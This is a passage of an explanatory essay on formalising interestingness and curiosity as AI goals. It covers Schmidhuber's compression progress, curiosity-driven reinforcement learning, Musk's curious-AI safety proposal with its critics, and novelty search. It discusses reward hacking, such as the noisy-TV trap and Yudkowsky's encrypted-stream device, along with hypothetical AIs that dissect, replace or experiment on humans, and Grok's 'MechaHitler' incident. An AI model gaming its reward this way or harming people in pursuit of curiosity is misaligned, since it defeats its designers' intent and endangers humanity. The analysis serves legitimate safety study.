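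He also notes that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, would be content with a future that repeated the best experiences forever. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* saw no objection to becoming "orgasmium", matter that does nothing except feel pleasure, once nobody else needed help. If leaving out boredom destroys nearly all value, then by Yudkowsky's standard these people's ideal future is about as bad as one full of paperclips. Yudkowsky might expect them to change their minds if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls the idea that people would converge in this way a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Without it, he thinks, the argument could make almost any two people paperclip maximizers by each other's standards.

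Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In his paraphrase, the book argues that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it is far more powerful, and that minds containing anything of value are rare. Hanson replies that this would apply just as well to human descendants, whom culture and natural selection will also change. Some people objected that AI would change faster, or that human desires are harder to reshape, and he answers that culture changes human values quickly too. He doubts that joy is rare, that training reveals nothing about what a mind will want later, and that people can influence AI only at the start. People might instead have a long period in which to respond to what AIs do and reward some behaviour over other behaviour. If he is right about that, they could notice and correct an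 AI's lack of taste for variety along the way.

Falk Lieder and Erich Grunewald debated Hanson's doubt about prediction under a repost of his article. Lieder argued that evolution's side effects, such as a taste for artificial sweeteners, were foreseeable, because a creature with limited brainpower needs quick ways to detect what is good for it, and new things that resemble what is good for it will trigger them. Grunewald replied that nobody could have foreseen poetry, chess or monasticism in that way. Boredom offers some support for both views. A feeling that discourages fruitless repetition is easy to predict in an animal that has to find food, but few people would have guessed from it that some humans would take up chess and others would join monasteries to say the same prayers every day.

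## A formula for interestingness: compression progress

Yudkowsky's rule that an activity stays new while it teaches something is useful only if we can measure how much it teaches. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, reviews twenty years of work on such a measure. He scores an experience by how much it helps the observer shorten its description of everything observed so far. This one-line definition seriously challenges the view that "adventure and novelty" on Frankena's list has no short definition.

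The formula is meant to capture interestingness, the quality of being new in a way worth attending to, which random noise lacks. Most of the work on interestingness is in reinforcement learning, a kind of AI training in which a program, called an agent, tries actions and comes to favour those that bring a higher reward. The reward is a number, such as the score in a video game. But some games give no points until the player has done a long series of things right, and an agent that relies on the score may never get that far. Researchers therefore encourage exploration by adding an intrinsic reward, which the agent calculates from its own observations.

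### Rarity and surprise

The simplest intrinsic reward is for rarity. The agent counts how often it has met each situation and earns more for the less common ones. This works on a board with a hundred squares until the agent has visited them all equally often and has nothing further to aim for. It fails in a large world because, for example, two camera frames almost never match exactly, so nearly every frame counts as new unless the designer decides which frames to group together. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, point out that the reward depends completely on this grouping, which is the background choice of grain.

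In 1990 Schmidhuber used a predictor instead of a count. The agent has a model that guesses what it will observe next, and the reward grows with the model's error. An agent that has learned about corridors can predict one it has never entered, so another corridor earns it little. A common version of the reward, measured in bits, is

reward = −log₂(probability that the model gave to what happened)

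The reward is 0 bits for an event to which the model gave a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, and 10 bits for a probability of 1/1,024.

Now suppose the agent finds a television with 1,024 channels and a remote control that picks one at random. Even a perfect model can only give each channel a probability of 1 in 1,024, so every press gives the agent a reward of 10 bits, forever. The reward from exploring the rest of the building shrinks as the agent learns its way around, so the agent ends up in front of the television. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It arises because prediction error doesn't distinguish uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that no amount of data would remove. A perfectly regular pattern causes the same problem if the agent's model is too weak to learn it.

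### Curious agents in 54 environments

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how well agents could do with prediction error as their only reward. The 54 test environments were 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two simulated robots and two versions of a maze. The agents never received the score during training. They also got no signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well merely by trying to stay alive.

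The curious agents still scored higher than an agent that acted at random in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how they encoded the screen. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, while running out of lives brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times. So the agents learned to avoid dying because it was too predictable. A *Mario* agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels and defeated bosses. Two curious agents playing *Pong* kept up such long rallies that they broke the software running the game.

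These results are less general than they look. In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than a random one. Burda and colleagues suspect that curiosity suits so many of the other games because designers lay out levels to lead players from one new thing to the next. The results also depended heavily on the choice of features. Agents that tried to predict raw pixels did badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details caused most of their prediction error. The agents that beat random play in 75 percent of the games first reduced the screen to features that help identify the agent's last action. These features tend to leave out whatever the agent can't affect.

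None of the games produced the noisy-TV problem, so the researchers set out to create it in a nine-room maze, with the goal in the room farthest from the start. Agents rewarded only at the goal never found it, while agents with an added reward for curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. Then the researchers added a television whose channel the agents could change. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

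Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changed what the agent predicts. A network with fixed random settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to guess the list. The same screen always gives the same numbers, so the error, which serves as the reward, shrinks as a screen becomes familiar. With this reward an agent outscored the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game known for its rare rewards. To the researchers' knowledge, no earlier method had done so without copying human play or reading the game's internal state. But every new burst of static is an unfamiliar screen, so noise can still distract the agent.

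### Rewarding what the agent learns

An agent at the television is constantly surprised and learns nothing. Information gain, which Schmidhuber and two colleagues used as a reward in 1995, measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

information gain = sum of *p*(after) × log₂(*p*(after)/*p*(before))

The sum runs over the explanations the agent is considering, and *p* is the probability it gives to each. Suppose the agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, and the first toss comes up tails. The coin must be fair, so the probability of "fair" rises from a half to 1 and the information gain is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Later tosses are still unpredictable, so each would add another bit if we measured prediction error. But the agent already knows the coin is fair, so each one gives zero information gain.

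This solves the problem of the television, provided that the right explanation is among those the agent started with. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π. A short program can compute them all, but an agent that considers only how often one digit follows another will find no pattern and conclude that they are random. Keeping track of a probability for every way a complicated world might work also takes a lot of computation.

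Learning progress, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, avoids the list of explanations. The agent earns a reward when its predictor improves. Static brings no lasting improvement, and neither does sitting in a dark room, where the predictor is soon perfect.

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) tested a modern version with two networks. The first predicts the next observation. The second estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest round of training, and the reward is this estimate minus the actual error. When the agent watches static, the estimated and actual errors are equal on average, so the average reward is zero. In one test, the car in a simple driving simulation had an extra control that froze it and replaced its readings with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible combinations of the car's position and speed into 100 cells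 and counted how many the agent visited.

| What earns the reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| Error in predicting a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Prediction error on features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

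Noise reduced the performance of learning progress less than that of any other method, but without noise it came only fifth of the seven methods tested. Its lead in the noisy version is also uncertain, because each figure averages five runs that varied widely. The results were similar in a maze with 2,176 positions, where learning progress did best in both noisy versions and came a close second in the version without noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the new agent began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for the random-network method. Hou and colleagues still describe exploration in the presence of noise as an open problem.

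Learning progress also has a loophole. An agent can score very well on this measure by memorising everything it has seen, because it will then predict its past perfectly.

### Counting the bits

To close the loophole, Schmidhuber charges the agent for the size of its model. The total description length of its history is

total = bits to write down the model + bits to correct the model's mistakes

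and the reward is compression progress, the number of bits by which this total shrinks when the model improves:

reward = total with the old model − total with the new model

Both totals cover the same history, including the latest observation. Otherwise the description would seem to get worse whenever there was more to describe.

Suppose an observer has recorded a lamp for 10,000 seconds, writing 1 when it was on and 0 when it was off. The lamp came on every tenth second. The model sizes here are illustrative.

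| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| "On for a tenth of the time, at random" | 20 | 4,690 | 4,710 |
| "On every tenth second" | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The whole record, memorised | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Noticing how often the lamp is on saves 5,290 bits, and spotting the rhythm saves another 4,610. After that, the record can hardly be compressed any further. Memorising the record saves nothing, since the model is as long as the record, and no model would save any bits on a record of coin tosses.

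Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention*, says that data seem more regular and more beautiful to an observer that can already compress them. On this account, interestingness is the rate at which this beauty increases. A lamp that the observer fully understands is boring because it cannot become any more beautiful to that observer.

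Testing two models on an entire history takes too long, so Schmidhuber's systems used shortcuts. Most used only recent data. In one system from around 2000, two programs proposed experiments and bet against each other on the results, which rewarded each program for finding experiments whose results the other could not yet predict.

### Apples, melodies and jokes

Schmidhuber thinks the formula explains a great deal of human behaviour. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that replaces long records of falling apples and other objects. Einstein's theory then saved more bits by accounting for small deviations from Newton's predictions. A listener who has just heard a tune twenty times in a row can predict all of it, while one who hears a tune in a completely strange rhythm and tonality can find no pattern. People like tunes between these extremes, which contain something unexpected that the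 listener can soon learn to expect.

His example of a joke is the claim that four big F's drive all living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader's brain needs extra bits to encode the last word because it doesn't start with F. A moment later the reader thinks of the word that does, and the surprise fits a pattern after all. On this theory, the fun consists of the few bits the brain then saves.

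One advantage of compression progress is that its ratings change as the observer learns, rather than depending on a fixed list of topics that can go out of date. Eurisko, an earlier discovery program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had a built-in measure of interestingness that fitted less and less well as the program invented new concepts.

But the explanations are loose. Nobody has counted the bits that a joke saves, and many patterns that save bits aren't funny. Few people would be amused to notice that the gas bill arrives on the same day each month. A live report in The New Atlantis (2009) on Schmidhuber's talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, objected that much creative work does the opposite of simplifying. Even if simple equations underlie one of Jackson Pollock's drip paintings, people admire the painting and not the equations. Schmidhuber could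 answer that viewers need the painting to make progress on it. That might explain a first visit to the gallery, but it less easily explains why people return to a painting they know well.

It is also unclear which bits should count. In a video of a conversation between friends, the wallpaper and the flicker of the light take up far more bits than what the friends say. A slightly better model of wallpaper could therefore yield more compression progress than a new understanding of one of the friends. Burda's agents ran into a similar problem with raw pixels. A designer can tell the agent to compress words or faces instead, but that means choosing features and weights, as with the two shelves of books. Schmidhuber himself lists many such choices that the one-line formula leaves open, including what the model has to predict, how much of the history counts, and whether computing time matters.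 In one version, saving a bit counts as much as halving the model's running time.

### The encrypted stream

Yudkowsky put a different objection to Schmidhuber at the same conference. He described it in a 2016 talk, which his institute, MIRI, published as *AI Alignment*. By his account, Schmidhuber had proposed compression gains as the only goal an AI would need, since pursuing them leads to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would gain far more compression than science or art could provide from a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of digits, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

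Suppose the device starts with a million 1s and encrypts them with a random 256-bit key. The output looks like a million coin tosses. The AI can't find the pattern, because there are 2^256 possible keys to try, so it needs about a million bits to store the stream. Then the device reveals the key. If the AI already knows the encryption method, it can now describe the stream as "a million 1s, encrypted with this key", which takes 256 bits for the key and perhaps 50 for the rest. The description shrinks from 1,000,000 bits to about 300, for a reward of about 999,700. The device then picks a new key and starts again.

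It would be difficult to do better. An observer that can always store the raw data never needs much more than a million bits to describe a million bits, so it can't save much more than a million. The device delivers 99.97 percent of the maximum. A telescope or a novel delivers much less, because some of what it provides is noise and some is already familiar. Unlike the television, the device produces what the formula rewards.

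The gain from the key depends on the observer's limited computing power. An observer with unlimited power would have found the encrypted stream's 300-bit description immediately and gained nothing when the key appeared. But such an observer would also see every other pattern as soon as the data contained it, so no joke or theorem would hold its interest for long. The formula is meant for observers who can miss a pattern that is there, and encryption produces such patterns in large numbers.

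Whether the device would keep working once the AI knew the trick depends on a detail of the formula. In Schmidhuber's versions, the model has to predict each observation from the ones before it. The old model therefore fails on the second stream, while a new model with the second key written into it succeeds, and the AI is rewarded again. If a model could instead use a key that appears later to decode what came earlier, the old model would do just as well as the new one on the second stream, and there would be no improvement to reward. A designer could change the formula in this way, but the AI might then look for a device that varied the encryption method along with the key. In the same talk, Yudkowsky warns that when designers block one bad solution, the next best is often closely related to it.

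He mainly argues that people are bad at foreseeing which outcome will score highest. Someone who wonders what an AI would do to maximize compression progress thinks of observatories and symphonies, because people look for examples among things they already like. An AI that searches for the highest score has no reason to limit its search to those things. The agents in Burda's experiments could not have built such a device, so their good results at *Breakout* are weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do with a similar reward.

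The example rules out using the formula as the whole goal of a powerful AI, but it does not show that compression progress is worthless. A farmer can want more rain without wanting as much rain as possible. People who come to understand something may well have gained something good in itself, even if a warehouse of machines that encrypt and decrypt 1s would waste electricity.

Schmidhuber's overview, published the year after the conference, doesn't discuss the device, but parts of it bear on the problem. Schmidhuber separates the intrinsic reward from an external reward for things like reaching a goal or not bumping into walls. He also admits that curiosity can "kill the cat", but assumes the real world is benign enough for this not to matter much. He expects the intrinsic reward to fade in any world where there is eventually nothing new to learn, so that the external reward would then determine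 behavior. With the device, though, the intrinsic reward never fades. The external reward would have to outweigh nearly a million bits a round, and then almost everything would depend on what the designers had included in that reward.

### Judging interest in advance

An observer can also measure compression progress only after learning, which is too late to help choose what to study. In everyday speech, people call something interesting when they sense that there is more to find out. In *Position*, their slides for a machine-learning conference, Schmidhuber and Herrmann (2026) adopt this sense and define interestingness as "expected future compression progress under further engagement".

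Interestingness is a relation between an object and an observer. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, add the new object to the observer's compressed history and ask how much further the two could be compressed together. Pure noise can't be compressed. A book that repeats one sentence can be compressed on its own, regardless of what the observer already has. The most interesting objects also shorten the description of things the observer already has. For example, a Hungarian grammar would do this for someone with a drawer full of Hungarian letters they have never been able to read. The same object may teach a person a lot and a machine very little, which is one reason Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that language models can judge interestingness on a learner's behalf.

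An agent could try to learn which objects will repay study, but this is hard. The answer changes as the agent learns, and each example costs a round of training. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress on an object is enough to predict more. They imagine a graph of the shortest description found so far against the effort spent. It stays level for long stretches and drops at each discovery. The distance from the last drop to the present is the stagnation length, *s*, and they prove that, under two of the three assumptions they consider,

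chance of another drop ≈ 2^(−*s*)

up to a correction that depends on the size of the object. Ten more units without progress make a discovery about a thousand times less likely. The size and number of earlier drops hardly matter, although many practical systems follow the size of the latest one.

The three assumptions are about which objects the observer is likely to meet. Under the length prior, objects arise as if a monkey had typed them at random. Under the algorithmic prior, the monkey types programs, which print the objects, so patterns are much more common. The speed prior also favours programs that finish quickly.

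The priors give very different estimates of expected progress. The room for improvement, *g*, is the length of the best description so far minus the level of effort already tried, both in bits. If *g* is 100, another drop is about 99 times as likely under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior, and the expected saving from a drop is about 50 bits instead of 2. Together, these give roughly 2,500 times as much expected progress for the same graph so far. Under the speed prior, expected progress is practically zero, since a quick program would already have turned up.

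The proofs measure effort in bits of program length. The time allowed at each length is the longest that any program of that length can run and still stop, which soon exceeds the time any physical computer could run. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore also ran every program up to a certain length on three very simple kinds of computer, for at most 100,000 steps each. The largest set had about 2.3 billion programs. On all three, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement was still to come. The results for the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory. This is good evidence about the output of tiny programs, but it may not carry over to a library or a laboratory.

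Recent progress is also a poor guide to the encrypting device. Its stagnation length resets to zero every time it reveals a key, so it would always be among the most promising things to study.

One could object that people judge what is interesting by its content, not by the shape of a graph. A mathematician expects to keep learning from a proof for some time, and to learn nothing from a page of static. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that recognising the content amounts to choosing a prior, since an observer who knows what kind of thing it has met knows how such things usually turn out. The prediction is then only as good as that knowledge. They suggest that weather and living things have patterns at many scales, so each discovery leads to further puzzles and a long record of progress suggests more to come. They have no proof of this, and they warn that it may not hold for data that an AI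 generates for its own training, which could teach the AI something at first and then nothing more.

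## The proposal for a curious AI that finds humanity interesting

Elon Musk has proposed making advanced AI safe by making it curious. He argues that an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would keep humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. His company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, has made understanding the universe its mission. Unlike Schmidhuber, Musk offers no formula for interestingness, so his argument depends on what a future AI would find interesting.

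Musk launched xAI in July 2023 with the aim of building a curious AI that would find humanity interesting (Fortune, 2023). Scott Alexander quotes his reasoning in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Musk said that humanity is "much more interesting than not" and that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this plan to programming morality directly, partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous opposite in the *Super Mario* games. An AI that has learned to play a good character has also learned most of what it needs to play the opposite character, so a small disturbance might flip it.

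Alexander agrees that there is something creepy about building one culture's morals into an AI, and he worries that it could end moral progress. But he points out that Musk is still choosing the AI's goal, though indirectly, because choosing what deserves curiosity also involves values. One person reads every word about a royal wedding and nothing about plate tectonics, and another does the opposite, so deciding whose curiosity to give the AI raises the same problem as deciding whose morality to give it. Alexander also saw little evidence of the Waluigi effect in 2023. If it did occur, it could just as easily turn a curious AI into one that preferred moon dust to cities.

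### From understanding the universe to keeping people

Musk explained the proposal more fully in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He expects human intelligence to eventually make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence, and thinks it would be foolish to assume that people could control something so much more intelligent. The outcome would then depend on the AI's values.

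He argues that a mind must exist and be curious to understand the universe. An AI with this aim would therefore want intelligence to increase, last longer and take more forms. It would also want humanity to continue and expand, because a curious mind would want to find out where humanity will go.

Patel objected that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans are three separate aims. Musk replied that understanding requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness. This may link understanding to intelligence, but not to humans, since he expects nearly all future intelligence to be artificial. Patel added that people try to understand the universe without trying to spread chimpanzees. Musk answered that people have at least created protected zones for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. He also said he would tell Grok to remember who its "daddy"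 is and to expand human consciousness. He would hardly need that instruction if concern for people followed from curiosity.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds another gap in Musk's argument. The question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if humanity doesn't change. Musk starts with an AI that wants answers, which might make the world more predictable, but ends with one that wants something interesting to watch, which might make it less predictable.

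### More interesting than what?

Patel asked why an AI that was good at finding truths in physics would care about human consciousness. Musk said that Mars is rather boring because it is a bunch of rocks, and that a future in which the AI sees what becomes of humanity is more interesting. Patel asked whether humans are really the most interesting collection of atoms. Musk replied, "But we're more interesting than rocks."

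The proposal depends on what the AI compares humanity with. Someone who would rather read a detective novel than a blank notebook may still prefer another book in the library. Patel suggested that people are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online material for their book. They argue that even an AI with a drive for interestingness that found people interesting could do far more interesting things with their matter and energy.

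Musk granted that robots will do most of the colonizing of the galaxy. When Patel asked why the AI wouldn't find the robots more interesting, Musk said that scope matters as well as scale. That leaves a choice between counting things and counting kinds of things. A trillion robots far outnumber eight billion people, but if all the robots are the same model, they may count as only one kind. Musk had already distinguished scope from scale earlier in the interview, so he did not invent the distinction to escape Patel's question. Fortune (2024) also quotes him on expanding the "scope and scale of consciousness".

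He then asked how many extra robots or solar cells an AI would gain by eliminating humanity. The number would be tiny, he said, and the AI would lose the information associated with humanity and the chance to see how people might evolve. This is the strongest part of his case, because it only requires people to be worth the resources they use, not to be the most interesting things in existence. Those resources could be very small. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest could leave people the whole planet and lose almost no energy.

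The comparison assumes that the extra robots would be identical, but Patel replied that the AI could make a million different varieties. How much variety humanity adds then depends on the similarity measure and the grain. Humanity is one kind among 1,000,001 if every variety counts equally, but one of just two if the AI sorts minds only into built and born. Musk also assumes that people differ from one another in ways that matter. Any two people share about 99.9 percent of their DNA sequence, so an AI that compared people by DNA might treat all eight billion as nearly identical.

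Patel allowed that the AI might keep humans on Earth and give the robots their own star systems, then asked who would be in control. Musk didn't explain why an AI with a million kinds of robot would also want humans. He did say that types of consciousness matter, which at least specifies a feature that should vary. But if robots can be conscious, they might provide that variety too.

An AI that cared only about interestingness would keep people if

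what people add to everything else > what the best other use of the same resources would add

Musk compares humanity with rocks or identical robots, which would interest an AI very little. His critics compare it with whatever the AI would find most interesting, and Mowshowitz asks why an AI that cared about variety wouldn't simply make AIs that differed from one another. Keeping people would take few resources, but an AI that maximizes something would replace them for even a tiny gain, and Musk talks of maximizing the scope and scale of consciousness. His argument would work better for an AI that stopped looking for improvements once the world was interesting enough, but he doesn't propose one.

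The remaining choice is which observer judges what is interesting. When Musk calls Mars boring, he is reacting as a human, and a planetary geologist might not even agree with him. He also imagined an observer with recognizably human tastes when he told Patel that if the world is a simulation, whoever runs it will end it if it gets boring, and that they seem to like irony.

Alexander would like to think that people are objectively more interesting than moon rocks because they are harder to predict, but he asks which part of them is hard to predict. It might be how fingerprints form, while cooking might be only a dull consequence of a few taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and leave people with only nutrient sludge to eat. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would feel fascination at all, since it could investigate the world without that feeling.

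### Being studied

Even an AI that found people fascinating might treat them badly. Alexander notes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies usually fare badly. The AI might find human suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Musk's comparison with chimpanzees is only partly reassuring, because people have kept chimpanzees in laboratories as well as in reserves.

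A curious AI could also lose interest in humans. Alexander writes that scientists have sometimes set up colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen. Once they found out, they went back to experiments such as testing how long rats struggle before they drown. Schmidhuber's formula also implies that interest fades once there is nothing left to learn. Musk could reply that humanity keeps changing and that his AI would want to see what it becomes, but this would protect people only if they stayed more interesting than anything the AI could replace them with. Alexander suspects that after a thousand years of studying contented humans, the AI would start to find the idea of intelligent lizard-people more interesting.

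The AI might also use fewer resources by studying simulated people instead of keeping real ones. Alexander imagines an AI that dissects a few thousand humans, learns the basic principles and then runs simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the residents of the video game *SimCity*, who have little more than preferences about traffic. The seriousness of this objection depends on what the AI is trying to learn. A crude simulation might reveal general principles of intelligent life, but it couldn't show what Earth's actual population would do over the next century. A simulation accurate enough for that might take a lot of computation, and the simulated people might themselves be conscious.

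An AI may not need living people to keep information about humanity's past. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that values humans as historical relics and preserves their brains in amber, or records in a file how their atoms were arranged. Musk's point about losing information therefore applies more strongly to what humanity has yet to do than to what it has already done.

### Training an AI to be curious

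Developers would also need a way to give an AI the curiosity Musk has in mind. They can reward it for acting curious, but several goals could produce the same behavior during training. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test, uncovering Mayan cities in Guatemala and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. Its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could then be certain that nothing was there. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated. And by some formal measures of complexity, random noise would score higher than both people and rocks.

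In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to an early failure of Musk's related plan to make Grok truth-seeking. In 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk complained that the problem lay deeper, in the underlying model. The incident shows that a model's behavior can depart far from what its instructions were meant to produce. It is weaker evidence about whether developers could train a future AI to be curious, since xAI changed only the instructions and asked for bluntness.

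Alexander thinks developers should first get AIs to follow orders. The owner of an obedient AI could tell it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI with curiosity as its own goal would have no reason to stop. Obedient AIs are also useful for ordinary work today, so developers can practise on them before building anything much more powerful.

### Better odds

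Musk does not promise that his plan will work. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", that Grok might not adhere to its mission, and that trying is better than not trying. He called this the best goal he could think of. Zhao reports in *Musk's Latest Interview* that Musk told *The Economist* in July 2026 that people can only reduce the chance of a bad outcome. When the interviewer asked whether he still put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 percent, he did not deny it.

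Whether curiosity improves the odds depends on the alternative. It could well be better than a goal that gives an AI no reason to care whether people exist. But Alexander speculates that a near miss would be unusually bad with a curious AI, since it might experiment on people, which an AI with no interest in them would have no reason to do. He still calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan.

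Musk's critics have suggested other plans. Rob Bensinger, whom Mowshowitz quotes, favours an international ban on developing superintelligent AI, but Musk doesn't believe anyone can stop the technology. Alexander sketches a goal for the distant future, in which an AI is told to be moral as human literature understands morality, and then as people would understand it if they were wiser and more honest with themselves. He thinks anyone who tried this now would get it wrong. The goal partly answers the question of whose morality to use, but it explains "moral" with other undefined words, such as "wiser" and "honest".

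Musk doesn't always rely on curiosity alone. In January 2026, on the podcast Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, he named truth, curiosity and a sense of beauty as the three things that matter. He returned to truth and curiosity in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast that October. In Huxiu's Chinese translation of the interview, *Musk on Superintelligence and Embodied Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a curious AI would find a human society spread over many planets far richer than an empty universe. This comparison, too, leaves out everything else the AI might create.

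In December 2026 Musk gave a reason for keeping people that doesn't depend on their being interesting. According to Phoenix's *Musk Says Superintelligence Will Far Surpass Humans* (2026), he told a podcast from the magazine *Tablet* that civilization needs humans as a backup, because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not. An AI that wanted civilization to last could accept this reason, but it would lose the reason once it was confident that it could manage without people, because a backup is worth keeping only while the main system might fail.

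## Searching for new behaviour, and asking a language model what is interesting

Musk's proposal leaves a future AI to judge what is interesting. Today's exploratory programs also need a way to judge this, because they find far more than they can pursue. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley first tried rewarding a program for any behaviour unlike what had come before. They later helped to build a system that asks a language model what people would find interesting. If such a model has learned from human text what words like "novel" mean, perhaps nobody needs to define them.

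### A search without a goal

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidate programs, scores each one, and makes altered copies of the best. The score usually measures how close a program is to a goal, and this can mislead the search. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. To get free, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which looks like a step backwards.

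Novelty search instead leaves the goal out of the score and rewards candidates for doing something new. A simulated two-legged robot would at first earn rewards for falling over in different ways. Once it had used up the easy ways to fall, it could do something new only by staying upright for longer.

The algorithm records each candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers. It then compares that list with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were very new when they appeared:

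novelty of a behaviour = average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours

The highest scorers reproduce, and any behaviour that scores above a threshold joins the archive. Lehman and Stanley used squared distances in their maze experiments. Suppose *k* is 3 and the behaviour is the place where a robot stops. A robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its three nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3, or 3. One that stops 10, 11 and 12 units away scores about 122.

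In the mazes, a small neural network steered a robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Dead ends came close to the goal, so a robot could get near it and still be stuck. Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm 40 times with each of three scores.

| What the score rewarded | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average trials | Hard maze: runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
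| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Stopping close to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, a robot has to move well away from the goal before it can reach it, and rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring at random. The result held up when *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reran the experiment. Novelty search solved the hard maze in 48 of 50 runs, but it solved two even harder mazes in only 39 and 24 of 50.

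### What counts as the robot's behaviour

The formula uses a distance between behaviours, so somebody has to decide what a behaviour is. Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's end position. Two robots that stop in the same corner count as behaving the same way, even if one went straight there and the other wandered around the maze first.

This is a sensible choice because the goal of a maze is a place. But it builds the experimenters' knowledge of the task into the search, even though the search isn't given the goal. If they had defined behaviour as the direction the robot faces at the end, a robot could have produced every possible behaviour by turning on the spot. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the measure must suit the task and distinguish the behaviours an experimenter wants to tell apart.

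Lehman and Stanley also tested other descriptions of behaviour in the hard maze. One recorded the robot's position 200 times along its route, giving 400 numbers. The search still found solutions consistently, with no significant loss of speed, even though this description distinguishes an enormous number of behaviours, including slightly different detours. They suggest the search succeeded because their networks start small and grow, so simple routes appear before chaotic ones.

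Another set of tests laid a grid over the maze and recorded only the square where the robot stopped. Even with a grid of four squares, the search solved the maze consistently. With the worst grid, which had sixteen squares, it needed about three times as many trials as it did with exact positions.

The robot's distance from the goal was the description that seriously hurt performance. It treats all points on a circle around the goal as the same, so a robot in a dead end can count as a repeat of one that has found the right corridor on the other side of the goal. With this description, novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

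*Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the subjectivity of the behaviour function compromises novelty search. The maze results suggest that the problem is milder, because a designer can describe behaviour in very fine or very coarse detail and still succeed, as long as the description distinguishes locations that lead to different places. But every description that worked well recorded positions, and recording the wrong feature hurt the search far more than a poor choice of detail, which had little effect.

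Novelty search's success in the maze also depended partly on the outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, a robot could wander into empty space, where almost every stopping place was new but none helped it learn about mazes. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for goal-directed search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) likewise reports that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted settings, and that the most challenging part of the method is describing behaviours so that they can be compared.

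### Asking a language model

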